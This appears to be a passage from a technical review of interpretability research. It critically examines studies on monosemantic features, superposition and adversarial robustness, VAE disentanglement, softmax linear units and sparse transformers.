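Robustness can also mean learning well from bad data. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier learns better from wrongly labelled data with monosemantic features, which each respond to one concept, than with polysemantic features, which each respond to several unrelated concepts.

They trained a ResNet-18 without labels, using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent two altered copies of the same photograph similarly and different photographs differently. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its representations, replacing a chosen share of the labels with random wrong ones.

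They obtained more monosemantic features in two ways, by using a version of contrastive learning that doesn't allow negative activations and by adding a sparse autoencoder to the ordinary network. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the network's activations from a small number of active features. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Features | ImageNet-100, correct labels | ImageNet-100, 90% wrong | CIFAR-100, correct labels | CIFAR-100, 90% wrong |
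|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 34.4% | 54.5% | 35.7% |
| Non-negative training | 66.7% | 48.1% | 52.8% | 44.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder added | 66.2% | 45.9% | 54.4% | 39.1% |

A classifier can still learn when 90% of its training labels are wrong. With 100 classes, the right label appears 10% of the time and each wrong label only about 0.9% of the time. The classifier has to find this pattern without memorising the errors, and both monosemantic versions were much better at this than the ordinary one. They had no advantage when the labels were correct.

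The gains are large, but it isn't clear that monosemanticity caused them. Non-negative training replaces the whole pretraining method, so almost every weight in the network may differ. The sparse autoencoder changes less, because it leaves the original network intact. But it allows only 256 of its 2,048 features to be active at once, and that restriction might reduce overfitting whatever the features mean. In Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments with few labelled images, the non-negative version had lower training accuracy and higher validation accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation because many regularizers would have the same effect. A useful control would be a random layer with equally sparse outputs, or an ordinary classifier with stronger weight decay.

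Their mathematical argument doesn't close the gap, because it uses a score that depends on a feature's scale. They compare a monosemantic feature, x₁, with a polysemantic one, x₁ − x₂, in a problem with two classes. They score each feature by the distance between its two class averages, divided by the product of the standard deviations within the classes. The polysemantic feature scores higher with correct labels, but the monosemantic one scores higher when 25% of labels are wrong. However, doubling every value of a feature halves its score, even though a linear classifier could separate the classes just as well. Dividing by the square root of the product instead removes the dependence on scale, and the polysemantic feature then still scores higher at 25% noise, by about 0.88 to 0.65.

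Zhang and colleagues also report that monosemantic features helped on test images with added noise. This seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos's results, because features from non-negative training respond mostly to images of a single class and so are highly class-selective. But the studies differ in many ways, including which layers they changed and whether the network learned from labels. Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in every hidden layer of a network trained with labels, while non-negative training constrains only the final representation of a network trained without them. Selectivity near the output may be useful even if it is harmful in earlier layers.

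### Superposition and adversarial vulnerability

Polysemantic units may be a result of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Each feature then interferes with others. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

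On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the second term stays small, but an attacker can make it large by raising many features slightly. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 0.5, five times the change in any single feature.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such networks use more superposition when each feature is active less often, so Gorton and Lewis changed the amount of superposition indirectly, by varying how often features were active. Vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition, but it dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. This suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of overlap.

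The instrument probably violates the exclusion restriction, because changing how often features are active also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this but expect it to make networks with more superposition look less vulnerable. They also found that adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced superposition. Like Leavitt and Morcos, they concluded that causation runs both ways, and the same objection applies. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the training must have helped in some other way.

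They could not change superposition in realistic image classifiers, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several ResNet18 networks. The more robust networks' activations were easier to reconstruct, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but Leavitt and Morcos cite evidence that adversarial training makes representations lower-dimensional, and that alone could make them easier to reconstruct.

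Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different result using another measure. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share p of the total activation and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The effective number of features, F, is 4 when four features are equally active and about 2.6 when their shares of activity are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Dividing F by the number of units gives the paper's measure of superposition. Adversarial training increased F by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks, but reduced it by as much as 60% on ten-class tasks. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in late layers rose up to fourfold.

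Bereska and colleagues say this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The result counts against the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but superposition could still be harmful if adversarial training sometimes increases it and more than offsets the harm in another way. Their measure of superposition also depends on how evenly activity is spread, so it can rise without a change in how much the features' directions overlap. They agree that settling the causal question would require changing superposition directly.

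Stevinson and colleagues did this by forcing networks to pass information about k classes through a layer of only m units. When k is larger than m, the classes have to overlap. In a toy task, accuracy under attack fell sharply as the overlap increased:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
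| 5 units | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Moving right along either row also increases the number of classes, which makes the task harder. The added difficulty can't explain the whole effect, because a network with ten classes in five units scored 87.2%, while one with eight classes in two units scored 11.1%. The attacks also closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. For toy networks, this is good evidence that superposition can create vulnerability.

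The same intervention had much less effect on the success of attacks against realistic classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and trained them on CIFAR-10. Widening this layer from two units to ten reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The two-unit network, which had the most overlap, therefore kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack (20%) than the ten-unit network did (15%).

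Overlap did affect the form the attacks took. It predicted which other classes' scores an attack would raise or lower, with a correlation of 0.89 for two units and 0.16 for ten. But ten units are enough to represent ten classes without overlap, and attacks on the ten-unit network still succeeded most of the time. Much of its vulnerability must have another source, possibly superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control.

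## Disentanglement: separating the property from the information

A penalty intended to change how a network arranges information may also change how much information it keeps. This is a particular problem for disentanglement, in which each coordinate of a representation tracks one factor of variation. The β-VAE, one of the best-known methods for encouraging disentanglement, has a single setting that affects both the arrangement and the amount of information. If a representation trained this way works better or worse on a later ("downstream") task, either change could be responsible.

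### How a variational autoencoder works

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. Its encoder describes each image with a short list of coordinates, often ten, and produces a mean, μ, and a spread, σ, for each one. The VAE then draws a value for each coordinate from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and its decoder reconstructs the image from these values. The larger σ is, the less information the drawn value contains about the image.

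Training rewards accurate reconstruction. It also penalizes each coordinate's distribution for differing from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The penalty is a quantity called the KL divergence:

KL = ½ × Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1), summed over the coordinates

A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds 2.3 to the KL term, while one with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds only 0.8. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing, but it also gives the decoder no information about the image. The KL term is therefore roughly a penalty on the information passed to the decoder.

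### One setting, two effects

The β-VAE multiplies this price by β:

objective = reconstruction quality − β × KL

Training maximises the reconstruction term minus β times the KL term. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and researchers who want disentanglement use larger values. Suppose that recording an object's colour improves reconstruction by 3 and adds 1.2 to the KL term. At β = 1, recording colour raises the objective by 1.8. At β = 4, the KL penalty is 4.8, so recording colour lowers the objective by 1.8 and the best code leaves it out.

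Raising β can also separate the factors. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) traces this effect to the encoder adding noise to each coordinate independently. Suppose an object's size affects many pixels and must be encoded precisely, with noise σ = 0.1, while colour needs only σ = 0.5. If each factor has its own coordinate, the noise levels can differ, but if both coordinates contain an equal mixture of size and colour, both need σ = 0.1 to keep size precise. This adds about 1.5 to the KL term, and so about 6 to the loss at β = 4. If size and colour needed the same precision, mixing them would not increase the KL term, so raising β would not favour separating them.

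A higher β strengthens the incentive both to separate factors and to drop them. An experiment that varies β and measures downstream accuracy violates the exclusion restriction, because β can affect accuracy through lost information as well as through disentanglement. The lost information probably matters, since in *Balancing Information Preservation and Disentanglement in Self-Supervised Music Representation Learning* (2025), the versions of a music model that reconstructed their input better were generally also better at downstream classification.

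### Two measures that can disagree

Researchers usually measure disentanglement on artificial images, for which they know every factor. To compute the FactorVAE score, a researcher repeatedly generates a batch of images that share one factor, such as size, while the other factors vary. For each batch, she finds the coordinate of the model's representation that varies least and uses it to guess which factor was constant. The score is the proportion of correct guesses.

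The mutual information gap (MIG) instead scores each factor and averages the scores over all factors. A factor's score is the amount of information the most informative coordinate carries about it, minus the amount the second most informative coordinate carries, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

Consider a representation with three coordinates, one for colour and two identical ones for size. Its FactorVAE score is perfect, because each coordinate identifies a single factor. Its MIG is only 0.5, the average of a gap of 1 for colour and a gap of 0 for size, since the two size coordinates are equally informative. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) describes the FactorVAE score as mainly about modularity (one factor per coordinate) and the MIG as mainly about compactness (one coordinate per factor).

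The disagreement is common in practice. Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained VAEs for *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* and found a rank correlation of only 0.44 between the two scores on 3DShapes, a set of images of simple objects in a coloured room.

### Unlabelled images are not enough

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data without further assumptions. If size and colour are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, each a mixture of size and colour, that are also independent and normally distributed. A generator that takes the mixed coordinates, rotates them back and draws the image will produce the same images with the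 same frequencies, so nothing in the images indicates which pair of coordinates is the "true" one. The theorem extends this to any set of independent factors with a probability density, using more complicated transformations than rotations.

The theorem doesn't rule out methods whose assumptions suit the data. For example, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires that small changes in different coordinates alter the output in perpendicular directions. In its synthetic tests, a model with this constraint recovered the original factors, up to changes such as rotating or reflecting the whole space, while a model without it did not.

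Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 VAEs, using six methods, six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 seeds for each combination. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. Models with poor settings often outscored models with good settings because of their seeds. These penalties therefore give only weak control over disentanglement, and differences between a few runs may be due to the seeds.

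Most of the penalties made the randomly drawn coordinates less correlated with one another, as intended. But the means, which researchers generally use as the representation, became *more* correlated as the penalty grew stronger. The exception was a method that penalizes correlations between the means directly.

To test whether disentanglement is useful, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the factors from each representation. They divided accuracy with 100 labelled examples by accuracy with 10,000, so a representation that made it possible to learn from few examples would score close to 1. More disentangled representations did not reliably score higher. On dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, most disentanglement scores did correlate with accuracy itself, but on other datasets the correlation was weaker or absent. The researchers warned that the disentanglement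 scores might partly reflect how much information a representation contains. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the negative result, because few of their models were reliably disentangled.

### Faster learning in abstract reasoning

Recovering a single factor is a simple task, so van Steenkiste and colleagues tried a harder one, modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. One, two or three factors, such as the object's shape or the wall's colour, stay constant along each row, and the network must choose the missing picture from six candidates.

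One study trained 360 VAEs on individual pictures and then 3,600 reasoning networks on the resulting representations. Every training step used 32 new problems, so accuracy early in training shows how well a network learns from few examples. Networks with more disentangled representations learned faster. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with another kind of VAE and also found a benefit only when the networks had seen few problems. However, the predictor of reasoning accuracy in the 2020 study was the VAE's reconstruction loss, which also reflects how much information the representation has kept.

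Van Steenkiste and colleagues expected any differences to come from how the representations encoded information, because most of their VAEs reconstructed the pictures well. Nai and colleagues doubted this. They trained another 360 VAEs, measured how accurately a linear classifier could recover the factors from each one, and called this accuracy informativeness. On 3DShapes, informativeness averaged 78% with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, so it varied considerably between VAEs.

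They also trained 360 networks with BYOL, a method that learns similar representations for altered copies of the same picture and doesn't explicitly encourage disentanglement. For every representation, they trained ten reasoning networks, five of a design called WReN and five transformers. The table shows the accuracy of the best representation of each kind, averaged over its five reasoning networks.

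| Dataset | Reasoning network | Best VAE | Best BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes | WReN | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| 3DShapes | Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Abstract dSprites | WReN | 68.7% | 72.2% |
| Abstract dSprites | Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% |

On 3DShapes, the best BYOL representations scored about 0.13 on Nai and colleagues' preferred measure of disentanglement, while the best VAEs scored 0.60 or more. If that measure is right, this task doesn't require a high degree of disentanglement. But by another measure, the FactorVAE score, BYOL was more disentangled than the VAEs on the same dataset, averaging 96% compared with 82%. The conclusion therefore depends on which measure one trusts.

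### Matching on informativeness

Nai and colleagues then asked whether disentanglement helps when informativeness is about equal. They adjusted each VAE's disentanglement score by subtracting the average score of the five VAEs with the most similar linear-classifier accuracy. The table shows rank correlations between the disentanglement scores and the accuracy of WReN networks on 3DShapes, before and after this adjustment.

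| Score | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps, adjusted | 10,000 steps | 10,000 steps, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.57 | – | 0.86 | – |
| FactorVAE score | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| MIG | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

At the end of training, informativeness predicted accuracy far better than disentanglement did. Nai and colleagues conclude that informativeness explains the benefits that earlier studies had attributed to disentanglement. Their conclusion is convincing for final accuracy but less so for early learning, where van Steenkiste and colleagues had found the advantage. After 1,000 steps, or 32,000 problems, most of the correlation between MIG and accuracy remained after adjusting for informativeness. Informativeness could hardly have explained that correlation, because its correlation with MIG was only 0.06. Nai and colleagues acknowledge a small early benefit,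 which had mostly disappeared by 5,000 steps.

Nai and colleagues' measure of informativeness also depends on how easily the information can be extracted. When they replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, accuracy barely differed between representations. Most of the VAEs had evidently kept the information, and the linear classifier's accuracy varied because some had stored it in a form that was harder to extract. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) score this ease of extraction separately in *DCI-ES* and call it explicitness. The form of a representation therefore did matter in Nai and colleagues' experiments, but whether each factor had its own coordinate mattered much less.

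### Rotating a fixed representation

Matching still compares different encoders, which may differ in ways nobody measured. A cleaner control would freeze one trained encoder and rotate its output. The rotation can be reversed, so no information is lost, but the factors no longer line up with the coordinates. The researcher then trains the same downstream network separately on the original and rotated outputs.

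Take a disentangled representation with one coordinate for size, s (−1 for small, 1 for large), and one for colour, c (−1 for red, 1 for blue). A 45-degree rotation gives

u = (s − c) / √2

v = (s + c) / √2

| Object | s | c | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small red | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Small blue | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Large red | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Large blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

If the four objects are equally common, s alone gives the full 1 bit of information about size, and c gives none. After the rotation, u and v each give half a bit about size and half a bit about colour, so the MIG falls from 1 to 0. Together, u and v still identify every object, since s = (u + v) / √2 and c = (v − u) / √2.

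*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* points out that rotating a VAE's latent space can make its coordinates lose their meaning while leaving reconstruction just as good. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) compares such a rotated space with a skewed one, in which the directions for size and colour are strongly correlated and some combinations are missing. Standard measures rate the skewed space as more disentangled, even though the rotated one is better for predicting size and colour.

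Whether a rotation affects downstream performance depends on the learner:

- **Linear regression** is unaffected. A weight of 1 on s becomes a weight of 0.71 on each of u and v, and the predictions are identical. This remains true with weight decay, because the squares of the weights still add up to 1.
- **A neural network** can absorb the rotation into its first layer. With normally distributed initial weights and plain gradient descent, it should learn equally fast on average. Adam, the training algorithm that Nai and colleagues used, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so a rotation can change how fast it learns.
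- **A decision tree** examines one coordinate at a time. It needs one question to find an object's size from s, but up to two from u and v. If u is clearly positive or negative, that settles the size, and otherwise the tree has to check v.

A null result with linear regression would therefore be little evidence about disentanglement, because the mathematics guarantees it. A result with a tree would be evidence about trees more than about learning in general. The same limit applies to studies that score representations with trees. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), when the number of labelled examples fell from 10,000 to 100, tree-based classifiers kept 89.0% of their accuracy with the paper's method and 86.3% with a rival disentanglement method. Trees are biased towards separate coordinates, so other learners might benefit less.

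Rotation is also a mild kind of entanglement. Suppose the second coordinate stores s × c instead of c. The representation still contains all the information, because multiplying the two coordinates gives c. But a linear classifier, which uses only a weighted sum of the coordinates, always gets the colour of at least one of the four objects wrong. A network that learns well from rotated factors may still learn slowly from factors tangled like this.

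### The case for separate coordinates

The best argument for disentanglement is that it can reduce the number of examples needed to learn a task that depends on only a few factors. Suppose a representation has 100 coordinates and a task depends on one. A learning method that favors sparse weights can find that coordinate from a small number of examples. After a rotation that spreads the factor evenly, the same prediction requires a weight of 0.1 on each of the 100 coordinates. The squares of the weights still add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 10 instead of 1. Sparse weights are usually encouraged by penalizing absolute values, and after the rotation this penalty discourages the correct solution.

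*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) tested this in the closest existing experiment to the rotation control. It compared frozen disentangled features with linear mixtures of them that contain the same information. Ordinary predictors did equally well with both. Predictors that favoured sparse weights did better with the disentangled features when the task depended on few of them and there were few training examples. Lost information can't explain this result, because only the mixing differed, so it is the clearest evidence that disentanglement itself can help.

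Conversely, the same study proves that under certain conditions, learning many tasks with the sparsest possible predictors produces disentangled features. In *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (2023), encouraging a model to use a few features shared across tasks improved performance on real data unlike the training data. In a synthetic test, pushing too hard for shared features eliminated the benefit. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel argue that networks trained to solve many classification tasks at once will separate the underlying factors anyway. But they mean that the factors lie in perpendicular directions, which need not align with individual coordinates, so a rotation would preserve this kind of disentanglement.

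Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Disentangled Shared Representations Improve Morpho-Transcriptomic Integration* (2026), which combines tissue images with gene activity, disentangled VAEs did better on some classification tasks and worse on others. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) concludes that disentanglement methods based on generative models have not consistently produced representations useful for downstream tasks.

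### Unseen combinations of factors

Another hope is that a network with separate coordinates for shape and position could handle a familiar shape in an unfamiliar place. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) left some combinations of factors out of the training images and tested whether VAEs could reconstruct them. The models managed only the easier cases, however disentangled they were. The result was the same when the researchers gave the true factors directly to the decoder, so poor disentanglement could not have been the cause.

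Classifiers have similar trouble. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), classifiers using the representations of disentanglement models often did no better than chance at identifying shape and size in new combinations, although they were accurate on unseen images with familiar combinations. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), more disentangled models tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar images, with a correlation of 0.63, but they did worse than networks trained directly on the labels. The correlation is hard to interpret because the researchers measured disentanglement partly on the unfamiliar images. An encoder that fails on those images would probably score badly on both disentanglement and accuracy.

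Some evidence points the other way. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) found that some VAEs gave sensible codes to combinations missing from their training data, and could also generate images of them. *FlowComposer* (2026) studies the recognition of new pairs of attributes and objects, such as a wet cat when the training data contains only wet dogs and dry cats. Removing the component that separates attributes from objects clearly lowered performance on every dataset. But that component only partly separated them, and removing it may also have changed what information the network kept, so this experiment is ambiguous in the same way as varying β.

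The type of combination probably matters. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), later work by Montero and colleagues found that highly disentangled models still fail when factors interact, meaning that one factor's effect on the image depends on another. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when both disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations are possible. The theory is based on the idea that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts.

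Liang, Qian and colleagues, in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, used a very simple task to look for the cause of the failures. They gave networks the exact horizontal and vertical position of a bright spot and trained them to draw it, leaving spots in one region of the image out of the training data. Standard networks failed in that region because their later layers mixed the two coordinates again. Networks did much better when they had to turn each coordinate into its own pattern of pixels before combining the two.

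## Sparsity and single-meaning neurons in language models

In a language model, a neuron that responds to one concept is the closest thing to a separate coordinate for each factor. A neuron here is a unit in one of a transformer's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers and process each word's representation separately. Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts, because unrelated texts activate them. Some researchers have trained models to have fewer single-meaning neurons and others to have more, and both groups reported better performance.

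### Why one neuron might have several meanings

The argument that polysemantic neurons are useful is based on superposition, in which features overlap. This overlap can also make networks vulnerable to attack. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model would benefit from tracking many more features than it has neurons. Because most features are absent from most texts, features can share neurons, though they will sometimes interfere with each other.

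Suppose a layer must store two independent features in a single number, h. Each feature is present (1) in a share p of texts and absent (0) in the rest. If h stores only the first feature, the squared error is 1 whenever the second is present, so the average error is p. The layer can instead set h to the first feature minus the second, and the next layer can decode a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This fails only when both are present, because h is then 0 and the next layer decodes both as absent. The squared error is 2 in that case, so the average error is 2p². Sharing h therefore gives a lower average error whenever p is below one half. If each feature appears in 5% of texts, sharing cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

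If language models depend on using the same neuron for several features, forcing each neuron to have one meaning should make them perform worse, because they would have to drop features or add neurons.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested this by changing the architecture instead of adding a penalty. An ordinary activation function treats each neuron separately. Theirs, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), makes the neurons in a layer compete:

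SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with much bigger shares for bigger numbers. SoLU multiplies each input by its share, so inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A feature that puts 4 on one neuron and a feature that puts 2 on each of four neurons are both vectors of length 4. SoLU leaves the first at about 3.8 but reduces the second to 0.5 on each neuron, a length of 1. Training should therefore favour features that have a neuron to themselves.

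Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, and the penalty disappeared. Across models from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), the difference in performance from an ordinary model was never equivalent to more than a 5% change in model size.

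To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, three of the researchers looked at the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They had a minute or two per neuron to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They succeeded for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones in models of up to 40 layers, and for 42% and 33% in the 64-layer model. With only 60 neurons from each model, the gap at 64 layers is about one standard error, so SoLU may not have helped the largest model at all. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so some of the gain did not come from competition between neurons.

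Elhage and colleagues worried that the LayerNorm allowed features to stay hidden. When SoLU shrinks a spread-out pattern, the LayerNorm can enlarge it again before it reaches the next layer. A researcher who inspects the neurons before the LayerNorm sees only faint activity and may ignore it. One of the team sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. His sorting was not blinded, so it is weaker evidence than the blinded ratings.

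The team later became more pessimistic about the ratings too, because a neuron with one meaning at high activation may have several at low activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined the full range of activations instead. SoLU therefore increased the number of neurons with one clear meaning when strongly active, without reducing the model's performance, but this is a weaker result than giving each neuron only one meaning.

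The recovery in performance is also ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues took it as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance returned once features could spread out again. But they had originally added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and that alone might explain the recovery. Multiplying SoLU's output by a fixed constant would be a useful control, because it would correct the scale without amplifying weak patterns more than strong ones.

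### Training against single-meaning neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, suspected that monosemantic neurons hold large models back. They had noticed that switching off a neuron for French text did less damage in larger models, and they set out to speed up what they took to be a natural decline. To find monosemantic neurons during training, they scored how unusual each activation z was for its neuron:

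score = (z − average)² / variance

Wang and colleagues then replaced the highest-scoring activation with the neuron's average, so that later layers would learn to do without it. That alone doesn't make the neuron less specialised. In their example, a neuron averages 1 and reaches 7 for cats. The obvious way to make the next layer receive 1 is to subtract a constant 6, but if training then pushes that value up to 2, the neuron's response to cats rises from 7 to 8. They instead reversed the sign, so that the next layer receives 8 − z, where z is the neuron's response. To raise that value from 1 to 2, training has to lower the response from 7 to 6.

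They compared this method with two simpler substitutions, which replace the same activation but don't inhibit specialisation. The table shows how much the score changed after one update in Swin-B, an image classifier. It also gives Swin-B's accuracy on ImageNet and BERT's average on GLUE, the set of language tasks from the experiments on syntactic attention.

| Training | Change in score | GLUE | ImageNet |
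|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.003% | 79.6 | 85.1% |
| Average substituted, neuron doesn't learn | +0.017% | 79.6 | 84.6% |
| Average substituted, neuron learns as usual | +0.044% | 79.8 | 85.1% |
| Average substituted, learning reversed | −0.013% | 80.2 | 85.1% |

The simpler substitutions are close to a placebo, and they make the result look weak. Few studies of this kind include such a control. On ImageNet, inhibiting monosemantic neurons in Swin-B made no difference. On GLUE, the method beat the better control by 0.4 points, but nearly three quarters of that advantage came from one of the nine scores, a test of grammatical judgement. The control that made neurons *more* specialised also did slightly better than ordinary training. Tuning raised the method's results to 80.5% and 85.2%, but the controls were not tuned.

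Wang and colleagues expect inhibition to help more during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. They tried this only with a small rainfall-forecasting model, where it lowered one measure of error by 0.3%.

### Training for single-meaning neurons

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity*. They first disputed the idea that larger models are less monosemantic. By one measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia language model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion version, but the 1-billion version is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion version. Larger GPT-2 models scored as more monosemantic than a medium-sized one.

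They then added a penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people prefer:

loss = DPO loss + 0.0001 × ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

Here z holds activations from one layer, zzᵀ measures how strongly they overlap, and I is what zzᵀ would be if they didn't overlap. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between zzᵀ and I. Yan and colleagues trained three Llama models on three small datasets. They also tried an L1 penalty, which encourages sparse activations by penalizing their absolute values. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-3.5 judged to meet the criteria.

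| Model | Dataset | DPO | DPO + L1 | DPO + decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | Toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 base | Reframing negative thoughts | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 base | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 chat | Toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 chat | Reframing negative thoughts | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 chat | Sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
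| Llama 3 instruct | Toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3 instruct | Reframing negative thoughts | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 instruct | Sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

Decorrelation beat plain DPO in every row, usually by much more than anything Wang and colleagues reported. Monosemanticity probably wasn't the reason. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to decorrelation stopping DPO from overfitting to a few shortcuts, and a penalty could do that without giving any neuron a single meaning. They applied the penalty to one layer at a time. The results depended heavily on which layer they chose, and the best layer differed between datasets. Picking a layer by its results would exaggerate the benefit.

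### Two proxies for one property

Neither study's penalty measures how many concepts a neuron responds to, although both studies describe their target as monosemanticity. Wang and colleagues' score mostly measures how rarely a neuron activates. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score when active is (1 − p) / p. A neuron that responds to a single concept found in 20% of inputs therefore scores 4, while one that responds to two unrelated concepts, each found in 0.5% of inputs, scores 99.

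Yan and colleagues' penalty has a different limitation, because rotating the activations doesn't change its value. Suppose 1% of texts are in French, another 1% are about dogs, and two neurons are 0 on all other texts. The table compares a layer that has one neuron for each concept to the same layer after a 45-degree rotation.

| | One concept per neuron | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for French | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
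| Activations for dogs | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Concepts per neuron | 1 | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues' score when active | 99 | About 50 |
| Overlap between French and dogs | 0 | 0 |

The rotation makes both neurons polysemantic. Wang and colleagues' score falls by half, while the overlap that Yan and colleagues penalize stays at zero. Training could therefore lower the first measure while keeping the second at its ideal value, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Unlike the overlap penalty, the L1 penalty depends on the choice of coordinates, and it favours features that have their own neuron. If single-meaning neurons were what helped, L1 would be the more natural way to get them, but it did worse than decorrelation in eight of nine rows and worse than plain DPO in four.

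The studies also differ in their models, tasks and stage of training. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to train the same model once with each penalty and once with a placebo, then count each neuron's meanings using a method that isn't part of any of the losses.

### Sparse weights

Weight sparsity is easier to measure, since it is the share of weights that are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Unlike a penalty, this method fixes the amount of sparsity, so training can't change it. The researchers also allowed at most one in four values to be active at each location, so weight sparsity wasn't the only property they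 changed.

The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. Circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

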